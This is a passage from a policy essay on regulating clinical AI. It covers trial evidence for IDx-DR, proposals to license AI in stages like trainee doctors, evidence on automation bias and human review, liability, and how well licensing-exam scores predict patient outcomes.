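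Later results have varied with how experts define the disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch evaluation in which three retinal specialists graded the images. The system's sensitivity was 91% under one set of criteria and 68% under another. For disease that threatened patients' sight, it was only about 62% to 64%. The version used in a German hospital study, *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, sorts patients into four grades of severity, so the system may have placed the serious cases it missed one grade too low rather than cleared them. A regulator in another country would therefore need to check the system against that country's criteria before relying on the American figures.

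### The objection that trials are too slow

Defenders of immediate use reply that patients come to harm while researchers collect data. The number harmed by waiting depends on how well the system works in practice, which the trial would measure.

IDx-DR's trial was also fairly quick. The first patients enrolled in January 2017. IDx applied for authorisation on 12 January 2018, according to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*, and received it on 11 April, about 15 months after enrolment began. The developers had by then been publishing on the algorithm for almost two decades, so the trial was a small part of the whole effort.

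A harder version of the objection is that language models change faster than researchers can study them and publish the results. By the time the Boston study of o1 appeared in *Science*, OpenAI already had stronger models. Similarly, by the time a randomised trial had followed patients for a year, the developer might no longer offer the system being tested.

One answer is to keep using the tested version, as IDx did when it locked its software for the trial. Patients then miss any improvements in newer models, but a newer model is not certain to be safer at a particular task, and the tested one has known error rates. The FDA also allows updates. IDx had to submit a protocol specifying which changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and would require a new application. In 2022 the agency cleared a later version, described in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, through a shorter process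 that compares a device with one already on the market. It is harder to judge how much of a general-purpose language model's record still applies after an update, because its behaviour can change across many tasks at once.

Some evidence gathered on one model should also apply to later ones. For example, how often patients follow a chatbot's advice to go to hospital depends largely on the patients. Raman and colleagues propose a public database of such findings, so that each developer does not have to start again. The findings would carry over imperfectly, since a new model might word its advice more or less persuasively. Raman and colleagues also argue that the early stages require few resources, because a small sample of real conversations is enough to test the task assumptions.

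None of these answers helps much with rare conditions. IDx's researchers calculated that they needed 149 patients with the disease to measure sensitivity, and they could find them among 900 people because nearly a quarter of those they analysed had it. If 1 in 100 people who consult a triage tool about a headache had a haemorrhage, a trial would need about 14,900 people with headaches to include 149 cases. A tool that accepts any complaint would also have to be tested on heart attacks, sepsis and every other emergency it might miss. A developer that wants permission soon therefore has good reason to ask for it one narrow task at a time.

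## The view that AI should gain independence in stages, as trainee clinicians do

Hospitals grant trainee doctors independence one narrow task at a time. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, of University Medical Center Utrecht, introduced the term "entrustable professional activity" for a piece of clinical work that supervisors can hand over to a trainee once she has shown she can do it without them. Two groups of researchers want regulators to treat AI systems in much the same way. A system would pass a test, work under supervision, and then gain independence only in the tasks where its record is good.

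### How a trainee earns independence

The scale that ten Cate, Chen and colleagues (2015) describe in *Curriculum development for the workplace using Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs)* has five levels.

| Level | What the trainee may do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Watch, but not act |
| 2 | Act with a supervisor in the room |
| 3 | Act with a supervisor outside the room who can come quickly |
| 4 | Act unsupervised, with only distant oversight |
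| 5 | Supervise more junior trainees |

A trainee has no overall level. She may be at level 4 for one task and level 2 for another.

One of the first tasks proposed for medical students at Utrecht is the "routine check-up of a stable adult patient". The student measures heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. She explains each step to the patient, records the results and reports them to the team. Once she reaches level 3, she may do this with no supervisor in the room, but only for stable patients, not for those who are getting worse.

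Before anyone grants that permission, the training programme should write down what the task includes and excludes, what the trainee must know, how many times supervisors must have watched her do it, and who decides. Ten Cate and colleagues recommend that several staff members sign the decision. They also suggest that permission lapse if the trainee goes between one and five years without practice.

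A knowledge test is only part of the evidence for the decision. In *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016), ten Cate lists such tests alongside short observations at work and feedback from several sources. Supervisors should also judge whether the trainee has integrity, reliability and humility. Humility matters in practice at level 3, where the supervisor is outside the room and depends on the trainee to recognise trouble and call for help.

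Readiness varies widely between tasks, even among doctors at the end of their training. *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities* (Schumacher, West and colleagues, 2020) followed 1,987 trainee paediatricians in 23 American programmes. Committees at each programme rated how much supervision the trainees needed on a selection of 17 tasks. Only 8 of the 17 tasks had at least 90% of trainees rated as ready to work unsupervised by graduation. Trainees had little difficulty handing a patient over to a colleague, but their average rating at graduation for common behavioural and mental health problems was 6.6, on a scale where 7 meant unsupervised practice. American trainees have normally passed at least two licensing exams before they start, so the exams had not shown which tasks these doctors could do alone. However, the ratings are supervisors'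 judgements, and the study didn't check them against patient outcomes.

### The proposal to license AI like a clinician

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman and colleagues propose licensing AI, partly because the FDA's rules for narrow devices fit general-purpose models poorly. Dattani (2025), in *From Software to Practitioner*, summarises two further problems. The rules are designed for software that stays the same after review, but developers often update language models. They are also designed for products with a single manufacturer, while a language model may combine the work of several companies.

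Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health economics institute where Bressman is a senior fellow, presents the proposed AI licence alongside the one for human clinicians.

| Element | Human clinician | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Competence tests | Accredited degree and national exams | Technical tests of predefined competences, called "AI national board examinations" |
| Supervised period | Clinical training | A pilot in accredited "implementation centers", which would be health systems with expertise in AI |
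| Scope of practice | Permitted services, patients and degree of autonomy | Permitted functions, patients and degree of autonomy, with guidance on supervising each function |
| Local permission | A hospital grants privileges and can suspend them | A hospital committee chooses functions from the licensed list and can switch the model off |
| Renewal | Continuing education and periodic tests | A yearly rerun of updated benchmarks, plus reports on clinical performance |
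| Discipline | A board can fine, suspend or retrain the clinician, or revoke the licence | A board can order probation, patches or extra safeguards, or suspend or revoke the licence, and publishes its actions |
| Liability | Clinician, health system or manufacturer | Clinician and institution under a restricted licence or for higher-risk functions; developer where the system has more autonomy |

The developer would apply for a licence for the base model, the general system that particular products run on. Ideally, a new federal board would oversee the scheme. The FDA could still assess models before release, so developers would not have to apply to 50 states. State medical boards could handle complaints and discipline.

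Liability is the part of the proposal that bears most directly on unsupervised decisions. Today a developer can sell a system as an aid and leave the clinician liable for its mistakes. Under the proposal, a developer that wants its system to act more autonomously has to accept responsibility for malpractice, as the maker of IDx-DR already does by contract. Dattani reports that clear liability rules could also allow an AI insurance market to develop. Insurers would then have their own reasons to find out how often a system is wrong.

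Bressman and colleagues give lower-risk functions as an example of where AI could act autonomously, with its developer liable. For higher-risk functions, a supervising clinician and the institution remain liable. The proposal therefore offers a route to unsupervised lower-risk decisions, but leaves open whether a system could ever qualify to make high-stakes decisions unsupervised.

### A median exam score and a rural clinic

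Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorse this approach in "A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI", which *JAMA* published in April 2026. They focus on agents, systems that set their own goals, plan the steps and carry them out without supervision. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gives the example of a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors.

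To work in a clinic, a model would first need to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three Steps of the USMLE and pass any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients there while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well, it would receive a licence, lasting one or two years, for a defined list of tasks in that setting. For example, it might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. It would refer anything serious or outside its list to a person.

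Both proposals make passing an exam a condition for entering supervised work, but Bressman and colleagues want tests built around the functions the AI will perform, while Bergman's group starts with the exams that doctors take. The leading models score above 90% on USMLE-style questions, so requiring a median human score would probably exclude few of them. Step 3 is a partial exception, since a developer would need new evidence of how a model performs on its simulated cases. The human median is also a standard for comparing people who will all go on to years of training. Nobody has shown that a model scoring above it is safer in supervised work than one scoring slightly below it.

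Bergman's group proposes that Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services, funded by fees from developers. Its certification would bind the states, but they would keep control of matters such as scope of practice, supervision and enforcement. Bressman would accept either a new office or an expanded role for the FDA.

They also disagree about where the supervised period should take place. An implementation center has experts to review the AI's work, but its patients and staff may differ from those of a rural clinic. Bergman would collect the record in the clinic itself, which would make the record more relevant. But his example is a clinic with few or no doctors, so most of the reviewers would have to work remotely or come from elsewhere. A longer period at a center followed by a shorter one at each new site seems more practical.

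Bergman is more willing than Bressman to see AI replace clinicians' work. He argues that tools that help doctors work faster can't make up a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors, and that only systems that handle some care with little or no supervision would add capacity. Emanuel has since gone further, predicting in Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026) that human review could lower performance as models become more accurate. If he is right, keeping a system under supervision for too long would also harm patients.

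### How a bill can shorten the stages

State politicians have taken up a looser form of the staged licence. The Cicero Institute's model bill, the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), distinguishes AI that informs from AI that acts alone, and preventive care from critical care. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a new system would receive a provisional licence for two years and would graduate when it performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider".

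The test for graduating is sensible, since it concerns performance rather than exam results. The entry rule is much weaker, because if the state fails to decide within 90 days, the company automatically receives its provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. An understaffed agency could therefore license a system that no official had examined, whereas a trainee doctor is never given permission just because her supervisor was too busy to watch her.

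Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. The institute's lobbyist was the only speaker in favour at an Iowa hearing in March, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026). Utah, however, has begun a trial of AI prescription renewals and plans to phase out doctors' review of each case, STAT News (2026) reports. The American Medical Association rejects licences for AI in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, but its own framework also requires AI to earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA*.

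### Responsibility and expertise

A doctor who harms patients through carelessness can lose her licence and livelihood, which is one reason to trust her to be careful. No comparable penalty applies to a model. *Beyond the Exam*, a paper on ethical limits for medical AI, argues that tests and simulated patients can show whether a system performs like a doctor, but not whether it can be held accountable as doctors are.

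Under the licensing proposals, the developer would bear the penalty, paying damages and losing sales if a board suspended its model. This works best when one company controls the whole system. If a second company adapts the base model and a third adds a plug-in, a harmful recommendation may come from any of them. Licensing the base model gives patients a company to seek damages from, but that company may not have caused the harm. A stricter scheme would require one company to accept liability for the finished product before a clinic could use it.

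Regulators may also lack the skills to run such a scheme. In a Medscape article reposted in Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026), Majid Afshar, a critical care doctor at the University of Wisconsin, says the field is still working out which measures to use. Eve Rittenberg, a Boston primary care doctor who co-wrote an editorial published with Bressman's proposal, welcomes it as "unique and new". Bressman concedes that many details are still unsettled and that oversight after release is "not the strength of the FDA".

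Implementation centers would supply some of the missing expertise, but both proposals also rely on each hospital to check the system on its own patients. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning tool, to show that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good results locally. In *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (Harvard Gazette, 2026), the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen points out that some hospitals cannot afford such checks. The rural clinic in Bergman's example would probably be one of them. Unless developers or the federal government pay for the checks, the places that most need AI will be the least able to supervise it.

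### Whether skill at one task carries over to the next

Supervisors can partly predict how a trainee will do on her next task from how she did on her last one, because many tasks draw on the same abilities. Ten Cate and colleagues map each task to the competences it requires and find that most competences are needed for more than one task. A student who can clearly explain a check-up has shown some of the skill she will need to take a history. The paediatric ratings show that such predictions have limits, which is why supervisors grant permission task by task.

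Even that limited inference is doubtful for a model. In the Medscape article, Liam McCoy, a neurology trainee and AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, describes a "fragile frontier" where a model can excel at one test and fail badly at another. He wants tests designed for AI instead of adapted board exams. Licensing a model only for named functions addresses part of this problem, because permission for one function doesn't extend to others. But a model's performance can also be fragile within a single function. A supervisor who has watched a student check 30 stable patients can reasonably expect her to manage the next one, even if he describes his condition in unusual words, whereas someone has to test whether such wording affects a model.

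Level 3 raises a further difficulty because it relies on the trainee to call for help. In the headache simulation that Sivanathan and colleagues cite, models seldom flagged that they knew too little to decide. In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues adapt the trust criteria for AI tools in medical education, such as software that screens applications. They keep ability and integrity and add benevolence, meaning alignment with ethical principles. Criteria for clinical use would also need to keep humility, which a licensing board could measure with simulated patients who hold back information, as Sivanathan and colleagues suggest.

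One argument for giving trainees early independence also doesn't apply to AI. ten Cate and colleagues warn that doctors who never bear responsibility in training may endanger patients after they qualify, so trainees need to practise acting alone. A model with fixed software learns nothing from working alone. If the developer retrains it on the cases it handled, its earlier record may no longer apply. A yearly retest would come too late for a model that changes every month.

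### One error across every patient

Doctors make different mistakes from one another, while every copy of a licensed model shares the same weaknesses. Suppose each of 1,000 doctors has a 1% chance of having a blind spot that seriously harms five patients a year. About ten doctors will have it, and they will harm about 50 patients a year. If a single model with the same 1% chance of that blind spot replaces all 1,000 doctors, the expected harm is still 50 patients a year, but there is now a 99% chance that the blind spot harms no one and a 1% chance that it harms 5,000 patients.

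A regulator could reasonably consider the second situation worse, even though the averages are equal. Cohen warns that medical AI can spread very quickly with little review, and that many of these products, if they perform badly, pose a much greater risk to the public than the average device.

Shared errors are at least easier to find and correct. Five injuries in one doctor's practice may look like bad luck, whereas thousands of similar ones form a pattern, and one patch can protect everyone. But someone has to collect the cases, and a patient whom the system wrongly sends home may go to a different hospital, which has no reason to report back. The public database that Bressman and colleagues propose would list models that a board had already disciplined, so it would help only after someone had noticed the problem.

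Suspension is also harder to use against a model than against a doctor. When a board suspends a doctor, her colleagues can often take over her patients. Suspending a model that runs hundreds of rural clinics would close part of the service in all of them on the same day, so a board might hesitate to do it. Regulators could reduce both dangers by limiting how many patients a newly licensed system may treat and raising the limit as its record grows. Bergman's licence, which covers one setting at a time, already does some of this. The clinics would still need a plan for when the system is switched off, including clinicians who can take over its patients.

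## The view that a person must approve each decision, and how well that works

Under the licensing proposals, clinicians would review a system less as its record grew. Other people want a doctor to approve every high-stakes decision before it takes effect, regardless of the system's exam scores or how long it has worked without a serious error.

People defend this rule for two reasons. The first is that a doctor will catch the system's mistakes, which researchers can test by counting the errors that reviewers miss. The second is that if a patient is harmed, someone should have to explain the decision and face a penalty if it was careless. This second reason does not depend on how accurate the system is, since even a surgeon with an excellent record has to answer for an operation she botched.

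### What the American Medical Association has adopted

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, comes close to this view. In June 2026 its policymaking House of Delegates adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". According to *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), the AMA's leaders must lobby for laws requiring AI tools to work "at the direction of the treating physician" and to come with auditable data on safety and efficacy. A draft resolution before the AMA cited the Cicero Institute's model bill and proposed a rival bill that would bar AI from serving as a "prescriptive or care management substitute for a physician".

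In November the AMA announced its new policy on licensing under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". The title of the AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* also distinguishes AI from physicians. The AMA objects to giving a machine the status of a physician, so a higher exam score would not remove the objection.

The AMA's other guidance is more flexible. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, describes a voluntary framework from October 2026 for AI agents that perform clinical functions. It includes questions for health care providers about what the system does, what evidence supports it, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is responsible for the outcome. The oversight may be "human or institutional", and it can change as evidence accumulates. A hospital might therefore satisfy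 the framework by having a committee check a sample of decisions each month, whereas the strict rule would require a person to approve every one.

The AMA's coding panel has also proposed billing codes for software analyses of scans, laboratory results and heart rhythms that are produced without a physician, according to National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*. The codes would treat some of this work as a service that needs no doctor, but they wouldn't give anyone permission to act on the results.

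The AMA represents physicians, whose work AI could replace, so its claim that physician oversight protects patients needs independent evidence.

### Doctors with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran an early test of whether doctors and language models work well together, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They recruited 50 American doctors (26 attending physicians and 24 trainees) and gave each an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The cases had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

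The researchers randomly gave half the doctors access to GPT-4 as well as their usual references, while the other half had only the references. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then chose the most likely one and suggested up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

| Who answered | Median score per case |
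|---|---|
| Doctors with usual references | 74% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 and usual references | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone, in three runs | 92% |

After statistical adjustment, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than doctors without it, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, with a wide interval of 2 to 30.

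Doctors would have scored far higher than 76% if they had copied GPT-4's best answers. Some may have dismissed good suggestions, and others may never have obtained them. The researchers had refined their prompt in advance, whereas 16 of the 25 doctors in the GPT-4 group had used such tools less than once a month or not at all. As in the o1-preview experiment on managing patients, the marking may also have favoured the model, because answers lost no marks for wrong items.

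The trial is weak evidence about how well human approval works, because the doctors had to decide what to ask rather than check a finished recommendation. GPT-4 is also an old model. But the result counts against the assumption that a doctor and a model together will perform at least as well as the better of the two would alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested that assumption in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments across many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people outperformed the AI and worsen them where the AI outperformed people. If that pattern holds in medicine, a doctor's involvement could help while she outperforms the model but do harm once it outperforms her.

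Some people expect medicine to reach that point soon. A viewpoint in *JAMA*, quoted in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, predicts that AI alone will probably provide better care than doctors, with or without AI, for "cognitive medical functions". Its authors include the chief executive of the AI company Curai Health and the investor Vinod Khosla, who have a financial interest in this conclusion, which is the opposite of the AMA's.

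Even if the prediction is right about average performance, a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if she reliably stops the few errors that would kill people. The value of review therefore depends on what doctors do when the machine is wrong.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial designed to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

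In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who received sound advice scored about 85% on average, and those who received flawed advice scored about 73%. The doctors had been trained in AI and were free to ignore the advice, but this did not fully protect them from its errors.

Every doctor in the trial had access to AI, so the gap does not measure how much worse the doctors given flawed advice did than they would have done without it. Some of the gap may exist because sound advice helped one group, rather than because flawed advice misled the other. The trial was also small and used written cases. Still, a hospital that relies on doctors to catch errors needs them to do well when the advice is bad, and the doctors given flawed advice did noticeably worse than those given sound advice.

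Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a similar result from a 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed. The 225 physicians in the study made harmful choices in about half of the decisions where the researchers had steered the AI's advice towards harm, compared with 2% when the advice was sound. Automation bias also occurs outside experiments, as when the Kenyan clinicians adopted harmful advice and the lawyers filed citations that a chatbot had invented.

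*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial of one possible remedy, a prompt reminding physicians to check more carefully. The trial involved 72 physicians trained to use AI and six cases. A prompt that works during six cases might not work for a doctor who has approved several hundred correct recommendations in a row.

A reviewer also can't catch an error that depends on information she never sees. Suppose the triage tool's recommendation for the woman who lifted a suitcase had gone to a doctor for approval. The doctor would have read the same incomplete history and might reasonably have approved routine follow-up. The doctor would have had to question the patient herself to catch the mistake.

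Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that when a patient mentions a headache or a rash while renewing a prescription, a clinician considers whether the drug is causing it. This is a good argument for having the patient talk to a clinician, but a much weaker one for having a clinician only read the software's summary and click a button.

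### Rare errors and the value of review

Review tends to weaken as a system improves. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, a doctor spends two minutes reviewing each one, and doctors catch half the errors.

| | System wrong in 10% of cases | System wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 500 | 50 |
| Errors that reach patients | 500 | 50 |
| Reviews for each error caught | 20 | 200 |
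| Doctor's time for each error caught | 40 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |

Patients are much safer with the better system, but the doctors still spend about 333 hours on review and prevent a tenth as many errors.

Doctors are also unlikely to keep catching half of the errors. With the worse system, a doctor who reviews 40 cases a day finds about two errors daily, which reminds her to look carefully. With the better one, she finds one error in five working days. She comes to expect each recommendation to be correct, and it nearly always is. Her employer can see that 199 out of 200 reviews change nothing, which is a reason to allow 30 seconds for each instead of two minutes. If the share of errors she catches fell from 50% to 20%, 80 of the 100 errors would reach patients. That is still far fewer than the 500 with the worse system, but each of the 80 decisions would carry a doctor's approval,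 so patients might believe someone had checked it properly.

Reviewers can also change correct decisions to wrong ones. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer corrects and *f* the share of correct decisions that she spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

Suppose that *c* is 50% and *f* is 2%. When the system is wrong in 10% of cases, the doctor corrects 500 errors and adds 180, so the total falls by about a third, from 1,000 to 680. When the system is wrong in 1% of cases, she corrects 50 errors and adds 198, so the total more than doubles, from 100 to 248, although she is working equally well. This could partly explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found losses where the AI was better than people.

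The result changes again if some errors are worse than others. Suppose the 50 errors she corrects are all missed haemorrhages and the 198 she adds are all needless scans. If a missed haemorrhage is 100 times as bad as a needless scan, she prevents as much harm as 5,000 needless scans would cause and adds only 198, even though she makes the decisions less accurate overall. Review is therefore most useful where it stops the system from wrongly withholding care. A hospital could require a doctor's approval before the system sends a patient home, but let it order scans without approval.

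Eight states enacted laws in 2026 that take roughly this approach to health insurers, limiting their ability to rely solely on AI to deny or reduce coverage, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*.

Hospitals can also measure *c* by planting known errors among the recommendations, as Qazi and colleagues did, and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would help keep reviewers alert, but someone would have to remove every planted error before it reached a patient. Hospitals could also have doctors record their own decision before they see the system's. This makes it harder to accept a recommendation without thinking, but it takes about as long as deciding without AI, so a clinic short of doctors would lose most of the extra capacity that made the system attractive.

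### Loss of skill

A reviewer has to be good enough at the task to notice a mistake, and routine use of AI may erode that ability. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, comparing the three months before its introduction with the three months after.

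The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors were missing adenomas in about 6 more patients per 100 than they had a few months earlier.

The study was observational, so other changes could explain some of the drop. Patients examined without AI in the later period may have had fewer growths, or the doctors may have been busier. The finding needs confirmation from a trial that randomly assigns doctors to use the software or not. But the doctors in this study were experienced specialists, and trainees who have always worked with AI may never acquire the skill.

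In the AMA's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026), 81% of the physicians surveyed used AI in their work and 88% were concerned about loss of skill. The concern is therefore common among doctors who use AI, though a survey can't show that their skills have declined.

Doctors could maintain their skills by handling some cases without AI. If the AI improves care, though, the patients in those cases would get worse treatment so that the doctors could remain competent reviewers. Simulated cases avoid this problem, but somebody has to pay for the doctors' time.

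### Who is liable when AI advice causes harm

Currently, a doctor who acts on AI advice is usually still responsible for the decision. American malpractice law compares her conduct with what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the same situation, and following a computer's recommendation does not automatically excuse her. The patient may also be able to sue the hospital or the developer, but it is less clear how courts should divide the blame. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*, write that increasingly sophisticated tools are making it less clear what counts as negligence.

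State medical boards have so far placed responsibility on the doctor too. KFF reports that leaders of the Federation of State Medical Boards have argued that physicians should remain accountable for their use of AI. In October 2026 the federation began work on recommendations for systems that diagnose or prescribe with little or no direct supervision. Utah's licensing board has objected to the state's trial of AI prescribing.

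The AMA wants to change who pays when clinical AI harms patients. Under a policy adopted on 9 November 2026, it will seek laws that protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or reject its recommendation (NewsBreak, *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*). If a defective product harms a patient, the policy places liability on the vendor, manufacturer or distributor. The AMA's liability framework also targets indemnification clauses, which can make a customer cover a vendor's legal costs (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

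Protecting doctors from lawsuits when they reject AI advice would support genuine review, because a doctor who fears being sued whenever she overrules the software has a reason to approve everything. But protecting doctors who approve bad advice would remove one of their reasons to check it.

Much therefore depends on what the law counts as a defect. A system that is right 99% of the time will be wrong for 1 patient in 100 even when it works as its developer promised. If those errors don't count as defects, the doctor who approved them may still be held responsible.

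The AMA's October framework offers a fairer test, at least in principle. Kallur explains that it assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that standard, a doctor with 30 seconds for each case would bear less responsibility than the hospital that set the pace. Requiring her to sign every decision would do little to protect patients, though it would give them someone to blame.

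### Whether a developer could answer instead

A developer can take over much of the liability, as the maker of IDx-DR already does, and a company can usually pay larger damages than a single doctor can. Explaining the decision is harder for a company to take over, because it can produce a record of what the system received and recommended but can't offer the patient a person who considered her case and made a choice. Some people think that nobody should face a life-changing medical decision without such a person, even if the system makes fewer mistakes. This is a moral claim about what patients are owed, so a clinical trial gives the people who hold it no reason to give it up. KFF cites polling in which more adults are open to AI in health care if a human does the final review. Patients' wishes are a reason to offer them a doctor, although a patient who would otherwise face a long wait may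 prefer to do without one.

But someone can be answerable for a decision without having approved it. The director of a clinical laboratory is responsible for blood test results that machines release automatically, most of which she never sees. She answers for the equipment, the quality checks and the rules that decide which results a person must examine. The comparison is imperfect, because a blood test is a much narrower task than deciding whether a patient with a headache can go home. A hospital that let an AI system make such decisions would need to name a responsible doctor with the power to switch it off and enough time to investigate its mistakes.

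## What an exam score predicts in a person and in a machine

A hospital that lets an AI system make decisions, with a named doctor answerable for it, would want to predict the system's mistakes before using it on patients. An exam score is the easiest predictor to obtain, and for human doctors it is more accurate than many critics of exams assume. Researchers have followed thousands of doctors from the exam into practice and counted patient deaths, readmissions and complaints. Their findings are hard to apply to a language model because those doctors had much more than an exam score to qualify them for practice.

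### Doctors' scores and their patients' deaths

In *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (2014), John Norcini and colleagues studied doctors who had trained abroad before practising in the United States. Patients had about a 4% lower risk of death for each standard deviation increase in their doctor's score on the USMLE's Step 2 CK. (About two-thirds of candidates score within one standard deviation of the average.) *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links weak results in two British postgraduate exams to disciplinary action about a decade later.

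Norcini's group later examined nearly 200,000 hospitalisations in Pennsylvania and found that patients of higher-scoring doctors had lower mortality and shorter stays, according to USMLE (2023). Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed the same records with a method that separates the influence of the doctor from that of the hospital. The reanalysis covered 150,907 patients with heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease, treated by 1,744 doctors. A doctor's score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death in hospital (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). Since 2.7% of the patients died, that is between one and two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

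The same analysis shows that exam scores leave much unexplained. Differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in mortality, and differences between hospitals for 12%. Patients of doctors who had trained abroad had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of American graduates with the same score, a bigger difference than the one associated with a standard deviation on the exam. The researchers worked at the NBME, which has an interest in showing that its exam works.

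The largest effect comes from an exam that doctors take after residency. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) linked the board exam results of 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors to 455,120 hospitalisations of older Americans. It compared doctors within the same hospital, so the results cannot be due to high scorers finding jobs at better hospitals. Within seven days, patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores were 8.0% less likely to die and 9.3% less likely to be readmitted than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. In that week, 3.5% of all patients died, so the gap in mortality was about three deaths per 1,000. Over 30 days, the difference in mortality shrank to 3.5%, and the difference in readmissions disappeared.

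Gray works for the American Board of Internal Medicine, which runs the exam. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) claims that "you can draw a straight line" from good exam results to good outcomes, which is too strong for a study that could not assign scores at random. ABIM also reports an 8% difference in seven-day mortality associated with scores on a newer test that doctors take during their careers. The researchers matched those scores with deaths in the two years before the test, so the result is a correlation and doesn't show that the scores predict later deaths.

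Gray and colleagues also looked at "milestone" ratings, in which residency programmes judge how far a trainee has progressed. These ratings, even those for medical knowledge alone, had no association with any outcome the researchers measured. This weakens the case for giving AI systems independence based on supervisors' opinions. However, *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* (Han, Hamstra and colleagues, 2023) reports that, among 9,340 physicians, those with low ratings for professionalism and communication were more likely to draw complaints in their first year after training.

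This also helps interpret some results that look bad for the USMLE. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* covers one group of family medicine trainees whose scores predicted later exam scores but not milestone ratings. *Pediatric residency milestone performance is not predicted* reports that scores also failed to predict milestone ratings at a children's hospital in Pittsburgh. If the ratings do not track patient deaths and the exams do, the mismatch may be due as much to the ratings as to the exam.

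### Which questions predict complaints

Some parts of an exam are better than others at predicting later problems. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed 3,424 Canadian doctors through their first 2 to 12 years of practice. Regulators in Ontario and Quebec upheld 696 complaints against them. The table shows how much higher the rate of upheld complaints was for doctors who scored two standard deviations lower.

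| Part of the exam | All upheld complaints | Complaints about quality of care |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 25% higher | No clear difference |
| Written clinical decisions | 51% higher | 77% higher |
| Communication with actors playing patients | 38% higher | 38% higher |
| Taking a history and examining the patient | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Solving problems after seeing the patient | No clear difference | No clear difference |

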